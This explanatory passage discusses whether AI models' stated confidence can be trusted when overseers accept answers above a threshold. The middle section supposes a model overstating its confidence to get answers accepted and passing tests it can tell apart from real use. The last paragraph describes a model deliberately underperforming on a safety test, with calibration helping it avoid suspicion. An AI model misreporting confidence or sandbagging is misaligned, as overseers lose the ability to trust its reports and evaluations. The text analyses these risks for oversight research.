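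Researchers can substitute something else for the right answer, but this changes what the confidence means. *Act or Escalate?* counted an answer as right if it matched a person's recorded decision. The study included dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, where 80% confidence would mean an 80% chance of agreeing with one survey respondent, not an 80% chance of being morally right. The models escalated 68% to 100% of these dilemmas, which may be appropriate caution but leaves most or all of the decisions to people.

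A model that is calibrated on questions with known answers may not be calibrated on questions without them, because these are a different kind of question. Nobody can test this by checking a random sample of the new questions, since there are no known answers to check against.

### Does the model report its confidence sincerely?

The threshold rule also assumes that the model reports its actual estimate. Training with a proper scoring rule rewards it for doing so, and calibration tests usually give it no reason to do otherwise. But a model may have learned to get its answers accepted, perhaps because its developer trained it on users' approval. If the overseer accepts every answer with a stated confidence above 75%, such a model does best by always stating more than that. It could still be well calibrated on a test that it can tell apart from real use, so a good test result doesn't guarantee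 good calibration in settings where overstating confidence gets answers accepted.

This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result. Barkan and colleagues offer some evidence that models report their confidence sincerely, since stated confidence strongly predicted which tasks the models accepted. But the models in that experiment had nothing to gain from misleading anyone about their chances of success. Random checks of high-confidence answers would expose a model that exaggerates its confidence, as long as the checks catch its errors and the model can't tell which answers the overseer will check.

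Better self-knowledge could also help a model that works against its overseer. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model that deliberately scores below its true ability on a safety test. To hit a chosen score, it has to predict which questions it can answer correctly. An overconfident model would score below its target, perhaps by enough to arouse suspicion. Calibration training could remove that clue if it improved the model's private estimates and not just the confidence it reports.
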